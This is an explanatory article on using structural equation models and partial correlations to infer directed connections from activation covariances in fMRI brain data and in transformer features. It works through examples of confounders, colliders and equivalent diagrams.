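# Inferring directed connections from activation covariances with structural equation models, in fMRI and in neural networks

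## Path models, brain regions and network features

A structural equation model (SEM) is a set of equations, usually linear, that express each variable as a function of its direct causes plus an error term. It can be drawn as a diagram with a box for each variable, an arrow from each cause to its effect, and a number on each arrow. Researchers estimate these numbers from covariances, which measure how much the variables rise and fall together. Geneticists, economists and psychologists used the method first. Brain-imaging researchers adopted it in the 1990s to infer which brain regions drive which others, and since 2025 other researchers have fitted similar models to the internal activity of language models.

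Inferring direction is difficult even with two signals that rise and fall together, because the first may drive the second, the second may drive the first, or something else may drive both. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach turned this list into a principle in a book published in 1956, after his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the stock example of a barometer that falls before a storm without causing it, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

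In Reichenbach's example, the leading man and leading lady of a touring theatre company usually eat at the same restaurants. The food is bad on one night in ten, and each actor then falls ill with probability 0.8. On other nights the probability is 0.1, so each is ill on 17% of nights overall. If their illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9% of nights (0.17 × 0.17), but both are ill on 7.3%.

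The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means:

$$\mathrm{cov}(X,Y) = E\big[(X - E[X])(Y - E[Y])\big]$$

With illness as 1 and health as 0, the covariance here is 0.073 − 0.029, or 0.044. That figure depends on the units, so people often divide it by the two standard deviations to get the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. Here it is 0.31. Swap the two actors and neither number changes. Regression looks more promising, since it fits a line that predicts one variable from another, and its slope, cov(X,Y)/var(X), does treat the two differently. But predicting the lady's illness from the man's gives a slope of 0.31, and predicting his from hers gives 0.31 as well. (With unequal variances the slopes would differ, but a change of units can do that too, so the larger slope is no sign of the cause.)

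Adding the food as a second predictor removes the path between the actors. Both actors are ill on 64% of bad-food nights (0.8 × 0.8) and 1% of other nights (0.1 × 0.1), so the two illnesses are independent within each kind of night. A regression of one actor's illness on the food and the other actor's illness therefore gives 0.7 for the food and zero for the other actor. The food is a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables that biases a fitted path when the model leaves it out. Someone who never recorded the food would have fitted a 0.31 arrow between the actors, in whichever direction they drew it.

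Reichenbach's list also needs two additions. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) points out that the list is complete only if the way the data were selected did not produce the correlation. If a log included only nights when at least one lead was missing, the two illnesses would appear negatively related even if they were independent. Two measurements may also correlate because they partly measure the same thing. If one region of a dartboard lies inside another, every dart that hits the inner region also hits the outer one, but it would be odd to say that hitting the inner region caused the dart to hit the outer one.

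The diagram of an SEM is a *directed graph*, a set of nodes with arrows between some of them. An arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y. If arrows run from X to Z and from Z to Y, then X is an indirect cause of Y. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables are in the graph. If nobody records Z, the influence of X on Y will look direct. The number on an arrow, such as the 0.7 from food to illness, is its *path coefficient*, the change in the effect per unit change in the cause with the other direct causes held fixed.

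Neuroscientists distinguish functional connectivity from effective connectivity. *Functional connectivity*, as *Causal Modelling and Brain Connectivity in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Friston, 2009) defines it, is statistical dependence between the responses of two regions over time. *Effective connectivity* is the directed influence that one region exerts on another. Correlations are enough to measure the first, but the second is a parameter in a model of how the influence works, so estimating it requires such a model. *The connected brain* (Razi and Friston, 2016) adds that functional connectivity can be derived from effective connectivity but not the other way round. If one node drives a second and the second drives a third, these two effective connections produce dependence among all three pairs. This is why, as *On nodes and modes in resting state fMRI* notes, a map of effective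 connections is generally much sparser than the map of correlations it produces. Fitting an SEM is an attempt to recover the effective connections from those correlations.

### What fMRI records

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity through changes in the blood supply. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. Active neurons use perhaps 10–15% more oxygen, but within about two seconds local blood flow rises by 30–50%. The extra blood flushes out haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen. This haemoglobin distorts the magnetic field, so the image brightens when it leaves, typically by only 0.6–0.8% of the baseline. The resulting blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal peaks four to six seconds after the neurons were active and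 takes 12 to 20 seconds to settle.

A scanner usually takes an image every second or so. In the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans, the interval is 0.72 seconds and each image consists of cubes (voxels) two millimetres on a side. A full set is 4,800 images per person, according to *Bootstrapping promotes the RSFC‐behavior associations*. The amount of independent data is smaller than this number suggests, because the slow blood response spreads each burst of activity over many images, and neighbouring images are highly correlated.

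The order in which fMRI signals change is not a reliable guide to which region influences which. *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging* (Bielczyk, Uithol and colleagues, 2019) explains that the delay between neural activity and the blood response varies across regions and people, and drifts over time. Neurons may fire first in one region and then in a second while the blood responds in the opposite order. The basic SEM for fMRI doesn't use timing, because it relates the signals of all regions at the same instant.

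Noise is another problem, especially when regions share it. Head movements and heartbeats disturb the signal. Breathing changes the carbon dioxide level in the blood, which widens the vessels and shifts the BOLD signal across the whole brain, so it confounds every pair of regions.

Logothetis (2008), in *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, stresses that the BOLD signal reflects the mass activity of a neural population, and that excitation and inhibition can rise together and increase BOLD without a net increase in the region's output. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured oxygen use and BOLD in 40 volunteers during arithmetic and memory tasks. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. So even the sign of a path coefficient between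 two BOLD signals may be misleading if it is interpreted as describing neurons.

Finally, researchers have to choose the model's nodes. A single voxel is not a meaningful unit of the brain, so they average many voxels into a region of interest, which holds millions of neurons. They may define the region using an anatomical atlas, the places that respond to a task, or an algorithm that clusters voxels with similar signals. Bielczyk and colleagues cite simulations in which anatomical boundaries mixed unrelated signals within a region, and every existing method of causal inference for fMRI did worse as a result.

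### What researchers record in a transformer

Language models are mostly transformers, neural networks that take in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output probabilities for the next token. At every token position there is a running vector of numbers, the *residual stream*. It starts as an encoding of the token and passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the step from layer *l* to the next as

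$$\mathbf{x}^{l,\mathrm{mid}} = \mathbf{x}^{l} + \mathbf{h}^{l}_{\mathrm{attn}}(\mathbf{x}^{l}), \qquad \mathbf{x}^{l+1} = \mathbf{x}^{l,\mathrm{mid}} + \mathbf{h}^{l}_{\mathrm{ffn}}(\mathbf{x}^{l,\mathrm{mid}})$$

leaving out some rescaling. The first addition comes from *attention*, which brings in information from other positions. In a language model it can draw only on the same position and earlier ones, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) spells out. The second addition comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Its hidden units are the *neurons*: each takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector, applies a nonlinear function and adds a multiple of its own output vector to the stream.

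A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes neurons poor nodes for a graph. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, with the directions nearly at right angles. Researchers therefore prefer to work with *features*. A feature is a direction or unit that they treat as a single variable, often because it responds to one recognisable concept.

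The common tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that researchers train separately while the language model stays frozen. For a residual vector **x** it computes

$$\mathbf{a} = \sigma(\mathbf{x}W_{\mathrm{enc}} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{a}W_{\mathrm{dec}} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. It turns **x** into a long list of feature activations, and the function σ, in the simplest version, sets negative values to zero. The second is the decoder, which multiplies each activation by that feature's direction (a row of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$) and adds up the results to rebuild **x**. Training minimises

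$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{a}\|_1$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises large or numerous activations, so that only a few features are active at a time. The list is typically 16 to 128 times as long as **x**. By 2024, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), researchers had gone from small models such as GPT-2 Small to finding millions of features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

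Using features as nodes is still a choice, as it is with brain regions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls features hypotheses about the variables a model uses, whereas neurons and attention heads are parts of the architecture. The dictionary may lack a feature for a narrow concept because a broader feature has taken its place. Two features whose encoder weights point in similar directions will tend to be active together partly because they measure the same thing, as overlapping brain regions do. The features also never reconstruct the activations perfectly. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) keep the remainder as an explicit error term, **x** = **x̂** + ε(**x**), and found that removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the two language models they studied. A graph of the features alone therefore leaves out something that matters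 to the computation.

To get data for an SEM, researchers run the network over many texts and record each feature's activation at each token position. This gives a table with a row for each position and a column for each feature. An fMRI dataset has the same shape, with images for rows and regions for columns, so the same software can analyze either. The network data differ in that attention can carry an influence from one position to a later one, so a cause and its effect may be in different rows. Marks and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each feature at each position as a separate node.

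### The two cases side by side

| | fMRI | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Node | A region that the researcher picks, averaging millions of neurons | A neuron or an SAE feature |
| Sample | One image, every second or so | One token position in one text |
| Is the wiring known? | In part; most connections run both ways | Yes, every weight and the order of computation |
| Is there noise? | Yes: scanner, breathing, heartbeat, head movement | None to speak of in the computation; the SAE leaves an error |
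| Can one intervene? | Roughly, with magnetic pulses or by studying lesions | Yes, on any activation |

Running the same text through the same weights twice gives identical activations, apart from rounding differences. The activations vary only because the texts vary, so the text is a common cause of every feature in the network. Since there is no measurement noise, the error term of an SEM fitted to features represents whatever the equation omits.

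An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and records what changes. Interventions are routine in neural networks. For example, one can run a network on the words "The teacher", give a single neuron the value it has for "The teachers", and measure how far the prediction shifts from "is" towards "are". Setting the value to zero instead is an *ablation*. Each test requires another run of the network, so testing millions of features takes a lot of computation. For the brain, Bielczyk and colleagues hold that only interventions such as magnetic stimulation or lesion studies can confirm a causal link. Researchers can now interleave magnetic pulses with scanning, as in *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI*, but a pulse through the skull is far less precise than setting one variable and leaving the rest alone.

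Interventions also give a fitted arrow its meaning. A coefficient of 0.7 on an arrow means that if we raise the cause by one unit from outside the system and hold the effect's other direct causes fixed, the effect should rise by 0.7 on average. If we spoil the actors' food, this prediction comes true. The 0.31 arrow from the leading man to the leading lady implies a false prediction, since giving him a stomach bug without spoiling the food would not affect her. Both numbers came from ordinary regressions on the same nights, and an arrow from the lady to the man would have fitted their two records equally well. When can we conclude from a fitted arrow which unit influences which?

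## How path coefficients are estimated from covariances

In the standard procedure, researchers choose the regions, decide which arrows connect them and in which direction, and compute the covariances among the regions' signals. Software then searches for the path coefficients that make the diagram's predicted covariances as close as possible to the measured ones. Each fitted coefficient therefore estimates how strong an influence would be if influences ran along these arrows and no others. The covariances can only partly test that assumption.

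### From a diagram to a covariance matrix

Take *p* regions and write **y** for the column of their signals in a single image, each measured from its own mean. One matrix equation then holds the whole diagram:

$$\mathbf{y} = K\mathbf{y} + \mathbf{e}$$

*K* is a square matrix of path coefficients. The entry $K_{ij}$, in row *i* and column *j*, is the coefficient for the arrow from region *j* to region *i*, and it is zero if the diagram has no such arrow. The diagonal is also zero, since no region is its own direct cause. The column vector **e** holds an error term for each region, which represents all influences on the region that aren't in the diagram. Researchers usually assume that the errors are normally distributed and independent of each other, so their covariance matrix, *V*, has the error variances on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

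Since **y** appears on both sides, the next step is to solve for it, which gives **y** = (*I* − *K*)⁻¹**e**. Here *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse looks opaque, but it is the sum *I* + *K* + *K*² + *K*³ and so on. *K* contains the effects that travel along one arrow, *K*² those that travel along two, and so the inverse adds up every route by which a disturbance in one region can reach another. (If the diagram has loops, the sum includes repeated trips around them, and it converges only if the influence fades from one trip to the next.) The covariance matrix of the signals follows directly:

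$$\Sigma = (I-K)^{-1}\,V\,(I-K)^{-\mathsf{T}}$$

The last factor is the transpose of the first, with rows and columns swapped. Σ is the *implied covariance matrix*, which contains the covariances the signals would have if the diagram and its coefficients were right.

Razi and Friston derive the same formula from a model of activity that changes over time. In their model, the rate of change is a linear function of current activity, *A***x**, plus random fluctuations **w**. If the regions settle into equilibrium much faster than the scanner takes images, the rate of change is zero at every image, so **x** = −*A*⁻¹**w**, and the covariances take the form above with −*A* = *I* − *K*. Razi and Friston consider fast equilibrium a poor assumption for fMRI, because the neural and blood responses are slow compared with the stimuli that drive them.

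The data supply *S*, the sample covariance matrix. To fit the model, the software adjusts the free entries of *K* and *V* until Σ is as close to *S* as possible, and the usual measure of closeness is

$$F = \ln|\Sigma| + \mathrm{tr}(S\Sigma^{-1}) - \ln|S| - p$$

The vertical bars denote the determinant, which measures the overall spread of the data in *p* dimensions, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. *F* is zero when Σ equals *S* and positive otherwise. If the data are normally distributed, *F* times half the number of samples is the log-likelihood lost by allowing only covariances that the diagram can produce, so minimising *F* is maximum likelihood estimation. If the diagram has no loops and the errors are independent, the result is the same as an ordinary regression of each region on its direct causes, but diagrams with loops require a numerical search.

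The data limit how many free paths a model can have. *S* contains *p* variances and *p*(*p* − 1)/2 covariances, which makes *p*(*p* + 1)/2 distinct numbers. The model's *degrees of freedom* are this total minus the number of free parameters, which include the free path coefficients and the error variances. A model is *identified* if the distribution of the data, given the model's assumptions, fixes its parameters uniquely. A model with more free parameters than *S* has distinct numbers is not identified, and infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well. Since each region has an error variance, at most *p*(*p* − 1)/2 paths can be free, as many as there are pairs of regions. Five regions thus allow at most ten free paths out of twenty possible ones. A model within this limit may still not be identified, particularly if it has loops.

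### Fitting and testing a chain of three regions

Suppose a researcher thinks that region A drives B and B drives C. The signals all have variance 1, so their covariances are correlations, which are 0.6 between A and B and 0.5 between B and C. Regressing B on A gives a path of 0.6, and regressing C on B gives 0.5. The error variances are 1 for A, 0.64 for B (1 − 0.6²) and 0.75 for C (1 − 0.5²). The model has five parameters and the covariance matrix *S* has six distinct entries, which leaves one degree of freedom.

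The sixth number is the correlation between A and C. In this diagram A affects C only through B, so the implied correlation is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30. If the observed correlation is also 0.30, the fit is perfect. Suppose it is 0.45 instead. The determinant of Σ is 0.64 × 0.75 = 0.48 and that of *S* is 0.4575. The trace term is exactly 3 and cancels *p*, so *F* = ln(0.48/0.4575), which is about 0.048.

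To judge whether this discrepancy is large, researchers multiply *F* by the number of samples (or by one less). If the diagram is right and the samples are independent, the product approximately follows a chi-square distribution with the model's degrees of freedom. With one degree of freedom, chance alone gives a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. With 200 samples the product is about 9.6, and chance gives a value that high only about once in 500 times, so the researcher would reject the chain. With 25 samples the same discrepancy would give 1.2 and the researcher would not reject it, so a model may pass the test only because there wasn't much data.

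The obvious fix is to add a direct arrow from A to C. Its coefficient is 0.23, the path from B to C drops from 0.50 to 0.36, and *F* falls to zero. But the model now has six parameters for six numbers, so it would have fitted any correlations, and the perfect fit is no evidence for it. Adding the arrow also reduced the path from B to C by more than a quarter, even though the correlation between B and C did not change.

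In fMRI the test has a further problem, because successive images are correlated with each other (*autocorrelation*). The test treats them as independent samples, so it rejects correct diagrams too often. If 200 images carried only as much information as 50 independent ones, the proper chi-square value would be 2.4, which chance would exceed about 12% of the time, and there would be no good reason to reject the chain. Bullmore et al. (2000), in *How good is good enough in path analysis of fMRI data?*, objected that the test's P values depend on an arbitrary choice of effective degrees of freedom for each region's signal. They also doubted that its large-sample theory holds for scans shorter than ten minutes.

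Lindquist (2008) points out in *The Statistical Analysis of fMRI Data* that shuffling the time points would not change the path coefficients. Lindquist calls this a major weakness, because the images in a single person's scan are ordered in time.

### From PET scans to fMRI

The geneticist Sewall Wright developed path analysis in the early twentieth century. Anthony McIntosh and Francisco Gonzalez-Lima brought it to brain imaging in the early 1990s, and their 1994 paper on the method appeared in a special issue of the journal *Human Brain Mapping* on network analysis. *Bibliography on Path Analysis in Functional Neuroimaging* counts eight contributions to that issue, including Karl Friston's paper on functional and effective connectivity. Early human studies used positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks blood flow with a radioactive tracer, and typically computed covariances across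 people. Different people are independent samples, so the chi-square test was better justified in those studies. Christian Büchel and Friston applied the method to fMRI in 1997 to study how attention changes the connections between visual areas. With fMRI, researchers could compute covariances over time within one person, which gave them many more samples, but those samples were autocorrelated.

*Meta-Analysis of the Structural Equation Models' Parameters for the Estimation of Brain Connectivity* (Guàrdia-Olmos, Peró-Cebollero and Gudayol-Ferré, 2018) reviewed 160 fitted models from 75 papers from 2001 to 2016. The average model had 6.7 regions and 10.7 paths, and the average sample was 25 people. Researchers used maximum likelihood for 71% of the models and gave no estimation method for 23%. For 89%, they didn't report whether the signals were normally distributed, although the test relies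 on normality.

A chi-square P value was available for 88 of the models, and 37 of these had a value below 0.10, which is a fairly poor fit. Some of these failures may be due to autocorrelation and some to wrong diagrams, and the P value alone can't distinguish between them. Only four models were reported with the share of variance explained. The reviewers calculated it for the rest, and it averaged 34%, ranging from 11% to 84%.

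Researchers used more than half of the models to compare tasks. In such studies they often keep one diagram and ask whether its coefficients change between tasks, or between patients and healthy people. The answer depends on whether the diagram is right, which the comparison does not test. Razi and Friston cite a simulation in which damage to one part of a network made interactions between distant parts look abnormal.

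### Where the arrows come from

Researchers traditionally use anatomy to decide which arrows the diagram may include. If dissection or tracer studies in animals have found a fibre tract between two regions, the diagram may have an arrow there. But anatomy permits too many arrows, since most connections run both ways. Researchers then have to remove some using their ideas about what each region does, and there are no rules for doing so, as Marrelec, Horwitz and colleagues (2007) point out in *Using partial correlation to enhance structural equation modeling of functional MRI data*.

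Alternatively, software can search for the diagram that fits best. Guàrdia-Olmos and colleagues classed 66 of their 160 models as data-driven, 63 as hypothesis-driven and 31 as both. An exhaustive search is rarely feasible. Each pair of regions has four possibilities (no arrow, an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, or both), so five regions allow 4¹⁰ diagrams, about a million, and seven allow over four trillion. Programs therefore add or remove one arrow at a time, and the diagram they stop at may not be the best. The reviewers also warn of circularity. If researchers use the same dataset to pick regions that respond strongly and then to pick arrows that are significant, the estimated effects will tend to be too large.

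*Enhanced inter-regional coupling of neural responses and repetition suppression provide separate contributions* (Gotts, Milleville and Martin, 2021) is a careful recent example of a search. Sixty people named 200 pictures in the scanner, half of which they had named about 30 minutes earlier. All the regions respond when a picture appears, so the picture is a common cause that would correlate their signals even without connections. To limit this, the researchers removed the average response and kept one number per picture and region, the height of the response's peak a few seconds after the picture appeared. The pictures came 8 to 14 seconds apart, so successive samples overlapped much less than successive brain images do.

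Gotts and colleagues then searched for the best diagram of seven regions, scoring each candidate by the Akaike information criterion, which favors a close fit and penalizes each free parameter. The best-scoring diagram had 11 of the 42 possible arrows. One of them, from the right temporoparietal cortex to the anterior cingulate cortex, was stronger for familiar pictures than for new ones, at least among the pictures that people were slow to name at first. People in whom this connection strengthened more also tended to show a larger gain in naming speed. This doesn't establish which way the influence runs, because a change in the reverse connection might have produced similar correlations. Gotts and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and say that it is hard to determine the feedforward and feedback influences among such highly interconnected regions with a statistical model.

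### Two diagrams for one experiment

Bullmore et al. used both approaches on the same data, so their study shows how much the results can differ. Twenty volunteers spent five minutes in the scanner judging the meaning of words and silently rehearsing them. The researchers chose five regions in the left hemisphere: the ventral extrastriate cortex (VEC), a visual area; the inferior parietal lobule (IPL); the prefrontal cortex (PFC); the inferior frontal gyrus (IFG); and the supplementary motor area (SMA). They merged the volunteers' signals into one series of 96 time points per region, so the analysis describes a kind of average person and leaves out variation among the volunteers.

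From the literature they found anatomical support for every connection except the one between VEC and SMA. That removed two of the twenty possible arrows and left eighteen, when five regions can support ten at most. Assumptions about function had to do the rest, and the researchers arrived at a *theoretically preferred* diagram with six arrows. They also ran a search, which started with no arrows, repeatedly freed the path that promised the largest improvement, and stopped when a fit index that penalises extra paths reached its maximum. The resulting *best-fit* diagram also has six arrows. Marrelec and colleagues give the coefficients:

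| Arrow | Theoretically preferred | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| VEC → PFC | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| PFC → SMA | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| IFG → IPL | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| IPL → VEC | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| VEC → IPL | −0.16 | none |
| SMA → IFG | 0.31 | none |
| PFC → IFG | none | 0.43 |
| SMA → IPL | none | 0.27 |

Both diagrams contain loops. In the preferred one, VEC and IPL influence each other, and the fitted path from VEC to IPL is negative even though the two signals have a correlation of 0.73, the highest of all ten pairs. Taken literally, this means that the visual area (VEC) slightly suppresses the parietal area (IPL). The best-fit diagram has no direct path from VEC to IPL.

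To choose between them, Bullmore et al. resampled the data many times and repeated the search each time, which gave a range for how well the best diagram fits. The preferred diagram's fit fell within this range, so they concluded that the data did not rule it out as the best model. However, this test assesses the diagram as a whole, and a diagram can fit tolerably overall even if a particular arrow is missing.

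### When a partial correlation must be zero

Marrelec and Benali (2009), in *A Theoretical Investigation of the Relationship between Structural Equation Modeling and Partial Correlation*, went back to the same correlations and checked the two diagrams pair by pair. Their tool was the *partial correlation*, the correlation between two regions that remains after one has removed whatever all the other regions can predict. It comes from the inverse of the covariance matrix, Υ = Σ⁻¹:

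$$\Pi_{ij} = -\frac{\Upsilon_{ij}}{\sqrt{\Upsilon_{ii}\Upsilon_{jj}}}$$

Two regions therefore have a partial correlation of zero exactly when their entry in the inverse matrix is zero. Inverting the formula for Σ gives Υ = (*I* − *K*)ᵀ*V*⁻¹(*I* − *K*), and multiplying this out for two different regions *i* and *j* gives

$$\Upsilon_{ij} = -\frac{K_{ij}}{V_i} - \frac{K_{ji}}{V_j} + \sum_{l \neq i,j} \frac{K_{li}K_{lj}}{V_l}$$

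where $V_i$ is the error variance of region *i*. The first term is there only if *j* has an arrow to *i*, and the second only if *i* has an arrow to *j*. Each term in the sum requires a third region *l* that receives arrows from both. So if neither region drives the other and they have no target in common, their partial correlation must be zero, however strong the remaining paths are.

In the chain from A to B to C, regions A and C have no arrow between them and no common target, so the diagram implies that their partial correlation given B is zero. In the example data it is (0.45 − 0.30)/√(0.64 × 0.75), or 0.22. This reflects the same misfit that *F* measured earlier, because that value of *F* equals −ln(1 − 0.22²), apart from rounding.

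Because of the sum in the formula, two variables can have a non-zero partial correlation without being connected. Suppose A and C are independent and both drive B, each with a path of 0.6. B is then a *collider*, a variable with arrows coming in from two others. A and C are uncorrelated, but their partial correlation given B is −0.56. Once we know B's value, a low A makes a high C more likely, since something must have brought B to that level. Controlling for a common effect therefore creates a misleading correlation, whereas controlling for a common cause removes one, as it did when the actors' food entered the regression. If we join every pair of variables that share an effect and then drop the arrowheads, we get what graph theorists call the *moral graph*, because it "marries" the parents of each child.

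An unrecorded common cause has a similar effect. The derivation assumes that *V* is diagonal, but a hidden influence on two regions would make their errors correlate. The regions could then have a non-zero partial correlation without an arrow between them or a common target. Conversely, two connected regions can have a partial correlation of zero if the terms in the formula happen to cancel, though Marrelec and Benali consider this unlikely.

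The preferred diagram requires four of the ten partial correlations to be zero, and the best-fit diagram requires three. Marrelec and Benali estimated the odds that each coefficient is positive rather than negative, in decibels (10 dB means odds of ten to one). They took values above 10 dB as good evidence that a coefficient is not zero.

| Pair | Preferred diagram | Best-fit diagram | Evidence against zero |
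|---|---|---|---|
| VEC–SMA | zero | zero | 1.6 dB |
| PFC–IPL | zero | zero | 9.7 dB |
| VEC–IFG | free | zero | 6.4 dB |
| PFC–IFG | zero | free | 12.4 dB |
| SMA–IPL | zero | free | 13.1 dB |

Two of the preferred diagram's four constraints fail, both for pairs that have arrows only in the best-fit diagram. Marrelec and Benali suggest that a researcher who had only the preferred diagram could have used these failures to see where to add connections. An overall measure of fit would not have shown where to add them.

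The evidence is modest, though. The two violations correspond to odds of about 17 to 1 and 20 to 1, and inverting the published correlation matrix gives partial correlations of only 0.16 and 0.17. The calculation treats the 96 time points as independent, but the images are autocorrelated, so the true odds are probably lower. The check also favors the best-fit diagram, because the search built that diagram from the same correlations, yet one of its constraints is still only 0.3 dB from the threshold. The result is a reason to doubt the preferred diagram, but it isn't strong independent support for the best-fit one.

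Partial correlations distinguish directly connected pairs from the others far better than ordinary correlations do. All ten ordinary correlations in this dataset are significant at the 0.001 level, including the one between VEC and SMA, which have no known anatomical connection. PFC and IPL have a correlation of 0.63 but a partial correlation of only about 0.1. This is consistent with both diagrams, in which PFC connects to IPL only through other regions.

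Marrelec and colleagues also simulated data from each fitted diagram and tested the partial correlations. For both diagrams, the significant partial correlations matched the *skeleton*, which is the set of connections without their arrowheads. Pairs with a common target caused no false alarms because the paths into that target were too weak, but stronger paths could have caused them. The simulated data also came from linear models with no hidden causes, which is the most favourable case.

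Even a skeleton with exactly the right connections does not show their directions, because the partial correlation of A with B equals that of B with A. Marrelec and colleagues therefore advise researchers to take the direction of each connection from prior knowledge alone.

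## Why a reversed arrow can fit the data equally well

A partial correlation has no direction but a path coefficient does, so one might hope to find the direction by fitting an SEM each way and comparing the results. With two variables this never works. Suppose x drives y through the equation y = 2x + e, where x and the error e are independent and each has variance 1. Then cov(x, y) is 2 and var(y) is 2² × 1 + 1 = 5, so the covariance matrix is

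$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose y drives x instead. Let y have variance 5 and let x = 0.4y + e′, where e′ is independent of y and has variance 0.2. The covariance is 0.4 × 5 = 2 and var(x) is 0.4² × 5 + 0.2 = 1, so the covariance matrix is the same as before.

These numbers aren't special. If y = bx + e, with var(x) = s and var(e) = v, the reversed equation x = cy + e′ gives the same matrix when

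$$c = \frac{bs}{b^2s+v}, \qquad \mathrm{var}(e') = \frac{sv}{b^2s+v}$$

Both expressions always have a valid value, so for every model with one arrow between two variables, there is a model with the arrow reversed that fits the data equally well. This holds for both brain regions and features of a neural network.

The reversed model's error variance is smaller (0.2 against 1) only because of the units, so it isn't evidence about the arrow's direction. Each model explains 80% of the variance of its effect, and if we rescale y to have variance 1, both slopes are 0.89 and both error variances are 0.2. The models still predict different effects of an intervention. If we raise x by one unit from outside, y rises by 2 in the first model and doesn't change in the second.

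If the first model produced the data, the reversed error is e′ = x − 0.4y = 0.2x − 0.4e. This error mixes the true cause x with the true error e, but it is uncorrelated with y. When x and e are normally distributed, uncorrelated also means independent, so the reversed model meets every assumption of the standard SEM. With other distributions, e′ and y usually remain dependent in a way that covariance doesn't measure, and some methods use this dependence to infer direction.

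### Chains, common causes and colliders

With three variables, the covariances begin to give some information about direction. The earlier chain A → B → C, with paths of 0.6 and 0.5, implies a correlation of 0.30 between A and C. The reversed chain A ← B ← C and the common-cause model A ← B → C imply the same correlation. In all three models, the correlation between A and C is the product of the other two correlations.

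The three diagrams therefore always fit the data equally well. When the observed correlation was 0.45, for example, the other two would have misfit by exactly as much as the chain did. A researcher who rejects the chain for poor fit must also reject the other two, and a good fit for the chain supports its reversal just as much.

In the collider A → B ← C, by contrast, A and C are independent causes of B, so their implied correlation is zero. If the observed correlation is 0.30, the other three diagrams fit perfectly and the collider has an *F* of 0.094. With 200 samples, that gives a chi-square of about 19, far above the threshold of 3.84. If the observed correlation is zero, the collider fits and the others don't.

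The choice among the three equivalent diagrams matters a great deal to anyone who wants to change the system. In a linear model without loops, the effect of pushing a variable is the product of the coefficients along a directed path, added up over all such paths, as Chen and Pearl, in *Graphical Tools for Linear Structural Equation Modeling*, explain. The three diagrams therefore make these predictions:

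| Intervention | A → B → C | A ← B ← C | A ← B → C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise A by 1 | B rises 0.6, C rises 0.30 | No effect | No effect |
| Raise B by 1 | C rises 0.5 | A rises 0.6 | A rises 0.6, C rises 0.5 |
| Raise C by 1 | No effect | B rises 0.5, A rises 0.30 | No effect |

The equivalence also holds without linear equations. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, derive it from Bayes' rule. The chain describes the data with the probability of A, the probability of B given A, and the probability of C given B. Since P(a)P(b|a) = P(b)P(a|b), we can replace the first two with the probability of B and the probability of A given B, which gives the common-cause diagram. The collider needs the probability of B given both A and C, which the chain's probabilities can't supply in general.

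### The rule for larger diagrams

*Equivalent models* have different arrows but can produce exactly the same covariance matrices. Verma and Pearl's rule states that two diagrams without loops are equivalent if and only if they have the same skeleton and the same unshielded colliders. A collider is *unshielded* if its two causes have no arrow between them. Chen and Pearl restate the rule for linear models with independent, normally distributed errors, which is the usual SEM setting.

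The skeletons must match because an arrow between two variables keeps them dependent whatever else one controls for. If there is no arrow, controlling for the direct causes of both variables makes them independent. So only the missing arrows are testable predictions. *Multilevel testing of constraints induced by structural equation modeling* (Marrelec and Giron, 2024) stresses this point for fMRI, where researchers usually concentrate on the arrows they have drawn.

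The unshielded colliders must match because they determine which variables to control for to make two others independent. Suppose A and C are each connected to B by an arrow, but not to each other. A and C can then be made independent only by leaving B out of the controls if B is a collider, and only by including it otherwise. But if an arrow also connects A and C, no set of controls makes them independent, and we can no longer tell from the data whether B is a collider.

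Marrelec and Giron give an example with five regions and the arrows 1 → 2, 1 → 3, 2 → 4, 3 → 4 and 4 → 5. The only unshielded collider is region 4, whose causes 2 and 3 have no arrow between them. Reversing either 1 → 2 or 1 → 3 gives an equivalent diagram, but reversing both would make region 1 a new unshielded collider. Reversing 4 → 5 would make 5 a cause of 4 alongside 2 and 3, which would create new unshielded colliders there. This leaves three equivalent diagrams, including the original.

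A single *partly directed graph* can represent all three. It has arrows for 2 → 4, 3 → 4 and 4 → 5, on which all three agree, and plain lines between 1 and 2 and between 1 and 3, on which they differ. To draw such a graph, one starts from the skeleton, adds the arrowheads of every unshielded collider, and then adds any others needed to avoid creating a new unshielded collider or a loop. Verma and Pearl call the result a completed pattern. Under these assumptions, covariances can establish no more about direction than this graph shows, and for a simple chain the graph has no arrowheads.

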